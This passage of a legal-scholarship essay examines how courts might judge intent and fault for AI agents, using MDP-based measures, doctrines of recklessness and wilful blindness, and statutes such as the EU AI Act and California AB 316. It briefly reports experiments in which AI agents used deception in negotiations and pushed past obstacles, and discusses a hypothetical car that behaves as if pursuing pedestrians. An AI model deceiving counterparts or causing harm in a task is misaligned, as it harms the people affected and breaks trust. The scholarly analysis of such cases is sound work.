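Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that accountability requires distinguishing intentional outcomes from negligent designs and actual accidents. But their method's three verdicts don't separate negligence from accident, since a "non-intentional" collision could result from recklessness, negligence or bad luck. An MDP also leaves out the agent's beliefs, which separate the legal grades of knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

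### Thresholds and standards of proof

The English jury direction separates the chance of harm from the strength of the evidence. The jury must feel sure both that the harm was virtually certain and that the defendant was aware of this. If a jury is completely sure that a driver knowingly took a 50 percent risk, it is sure that the driver was reckless, and the 50 percent does not measure its confidence that the driver intended harm.

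The intention quotient uses one scale for both the degree of intent and the strength of the evidence. The reckless driver in the traffic study got the verdict "not enough evidence", although the investigators knew exactly how it behaved. A court with the same information might confidently find recklessness.

Matching a threshold to a standard of proof requires knowing how common hostile drivers are, as well as how often each kind of driver reaches the threshold. Suppose 90 percent of hostile drivers have a quotient of at least 0.75, compared with 5 percent of other drivers. If one in a hundred drivers under investigation is hostile, a driver who reaches the threshold has about a 15 percent chance of being hostile, which is far too low for a conviction. If half are hostile, the chance is about 95 percent.

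The effect of an inconclusive score depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the prosecution must prove intention, "not enough evidence" favours the accused. But defendants sometimes bear the burden. Under the *Model Penal Code*, for example, defendants who claim they relied on a mistaken official statement of the law must show that this is more likely than not.

Neither the Code nor the English direction gives a number for "practically certain" or "virtual certainty", and judges may be reluctant to add one. In *Woollin*, Lord Hope wanted the direction to use as few words as possible so that jurors could understand it. The House of Lords also stressed that the jury must consider all the evidence. A quotient could be part of that evidence, perhaps presented by an expert witness, without deciding the case.

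### Acts without a plan

Automatism is a defence for people whose bodies moved without their control. The *Model Penal Code* covers such cases by requiring a voluntary act. It excludes reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, conduct under hypnosis, and any other movement that is not a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual".

In an MDP, an involuntary movement should count as a chance event, not as one of the agent's actions. If an electrical fault turns the steering wheel, the modeller should include the turn in the transition probabilities rather than the driver's policy. The modeller therefore has to decide which movements are involuntary before calculating anything.

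Software that does not plan is harder to classify. A fixed policy responds to each state automatically, like a reflex. But training shaped the policy according to the results of earlier actions, so it is more like a habit. Ashton and Franklin make the same comparison for model-free agents. Habitual movements can be voluntary under the Code, so the lack of a plan would not by itself amount to automatism.

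A lack of awareness could rule out the higher grades of fault. Purpose requires a conscious aim, knowledge requires awareness, and recklessness requires conscious disregard of a risk. Only negligence can apply to an agent that was aware of nothing, because it concerns what the agent *should* have noticed. For a driving program, a court would have to decide what a reasonable program would detect, or else judge the people who built it.

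Relying on an algorithm's own predictions also creates a loophole. Ashton warns that an algorithm might misjudge the likelihood of harm in order to avoid direct intent. A manufacturer could have a similar incentive to build a driver that never predicts harm.

### Using the measures to judge people

Algorithms are not legal persons, so they can't commit crimes, and courts judge the people and companies responsible for them. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described someone's mental state. In an American contract case, a man named Zehmer said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Gervais and Nay conclude that the law can treat what an AI does as intentional for a particular legal purpose without attributing a mind to it or granting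 it legal personhood.

They make an exception for criminal guilt because they think punishment makes sense only for someone who can be blamed. Instead, they would examine the decision to release the system. A developer who knows that an AI may behave dangerously and still puts it into a high-risk setting without adequate safeguards could be reckless, even without foreseeing the particular harm.

In Gervais and Nay's own experiments, AI agents kept pursuing their goals after repeated obstacles, and agents in a negotiation used deception to get better terms. These were controlled tests and don't show how all such systems behave. But Gervais and Nay argue that as such evidence accumulates, people who deploy AI agents will find it harder to say they were unaware of the risk.

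This suggests a more promising legal use for the intention quotient. If a manufacturer had run the traffic study before selling the attacker, it would have learned that the car behaved as if it were trying to hit pedestrians. Selling the car anyway could be evidence that the manufacturer consciously disregarded the danger, and the court would not have to decide whether the car itself intended anything.

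A manufacturer might avoid such tests to remain ignorant. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could then apply the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate avoidance of knowledge as equivalent to knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it doesn't. A manufacturer that had never suspected a problem would not meet this condition, though it might be negligent.

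### Judging AI without intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape liability by using programs that lack intentions. They propose two remedies, neither of which requires finding intent in the machine. The law could presume that an AI intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Alternatively, it could require the people who design, maintain and use the AI to take reasonable care, even where a human actor would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

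Their main argument concerns why the law considers people's actual states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that someone accused of making threats online understood the threatening nature of their statements, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of breaking the law by mistake. Ayres and Balkin argue that present AI programs have no freedom of speech to protect and can't be discouraged from speaking by such a fear.

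The presumption of intent would apply to machines a rule close to the one in *Smith*, which Parliament reversed for people. At the crossing, it would probably treat the late braker as intending the collision, since a probability of 0.8 is easy to foresee. It might treat the early braker the same way, although that car's quotient is evidence that it did not intend the collision. Ayres and Balkin's argument about liberty helps to justify the presumption for a machine. The argument is weaker if the presumption leads to a serious criminal conviction for a person, whose liberty is at stake.

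Applying the standard of reasonable care requires fewer claims about the machine. For defective designs, Ayres and Balkin favour the approach of product liability, which weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. An MDP suits this approach because an investigator can use it to calculate how much more dangerous a policy is than a reasonable alternative, and how much delay the alternative would cause. The investigator can do this without Pmax or the intention quotient, and without deciding what the car was trying to do.

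### Offences that depend on intent

Ashton points out that some conduct is wrong only because of the intention behind it. US commodities law bans "spoofing", which is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts. Traders routinely cancel orders for legitimate reasons, so without that intent there may be nothing to prohibit. US competition law also distinguishes an attempt to monopolize a market from vigorous competition partly by requiring a specific intent to monopolize.

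It would be too broad to presume that an AI intends all foreseeable consequences of its trades, since any large order may foreseeably move the price. Ayres and Balkin mention a 2023 US Senate bill that would instead remove the requirement of guilty knowledge for securities law violations involving AI, and hold people strictly liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. This would settle who is liable, but if the violation is defined by its purpose, a court would still have to decide which trades count as violations.

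The causal test that Ward and colleagues propose could help with that decision. An investigator could check whether a trading program would still place its order if the price were already guaranteed to move in the desired direction. A program that used the order only to move the price would have no reason to place it, but one trying to buy shares might. The result would concern the program's purpose, but Gervais and Nay note that when a trading system develops a manipulative strategy by itself, it may be difficult to find a person who intended the harm.

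### Whose fault current statutes concern

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act refers to both purpose and effect. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make informed decisions, leading them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made.

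The prohibition applies to the companies that supply AI systems and to those that use them. The European Commission's Recital 29, which explains the ban, states that these companies need not intend significant harm for the ban to apply. It adds that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors that they could not reasonably foresee or control. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed to influence behaviour or that "objectively aim" to do so. A measure of what a system's behaviour tends towards might be relevant evidence of an objective aim, even if nobody had written that aim down.

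The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. In July 2026, the law firm Abreu Advogados gave 2 December 2026 as the date from which they would apply. The new rules specify fault differently for suppliers and users:

- Suppliers break the rules if generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
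- Suppliers also break them if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- Users break them only if they use the system for the purpose of generating such material. Accidental generation doesn't count.

The rule on safeguards resembles negligence, because it depends on what a supplier should have foreseen and prevented. Reachability probabilities could help assess this. If a model treats the user as the agent, Pmax shows how likely a determined user is to obtain the prohibited material. The intention quotient would show whether a particular user was trying to obtain it, which concerns the user's fault and not the supplier's.

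There is little evidence so far of how authorities will apply Article 5. Its original prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

California's AB 316 deals with civil claims, in which people seek compensation for harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains that AI can behave in ways its developers don't foresee, which makes it hard for courts to apply rules based on foreseeability and blameworthy conduct. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault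 of others.

A carmaker in California therefore could not defend itself by showing that its car had independently learned to pursue pedestrians, however high the car's intention quotient. It could still use the same model to argue that the crash was unavoidable. If Pmin was close to 1 from the moment the pedestrian became visible, no driving policy after that point could have made a crash much less likely, which is evidence about causation.
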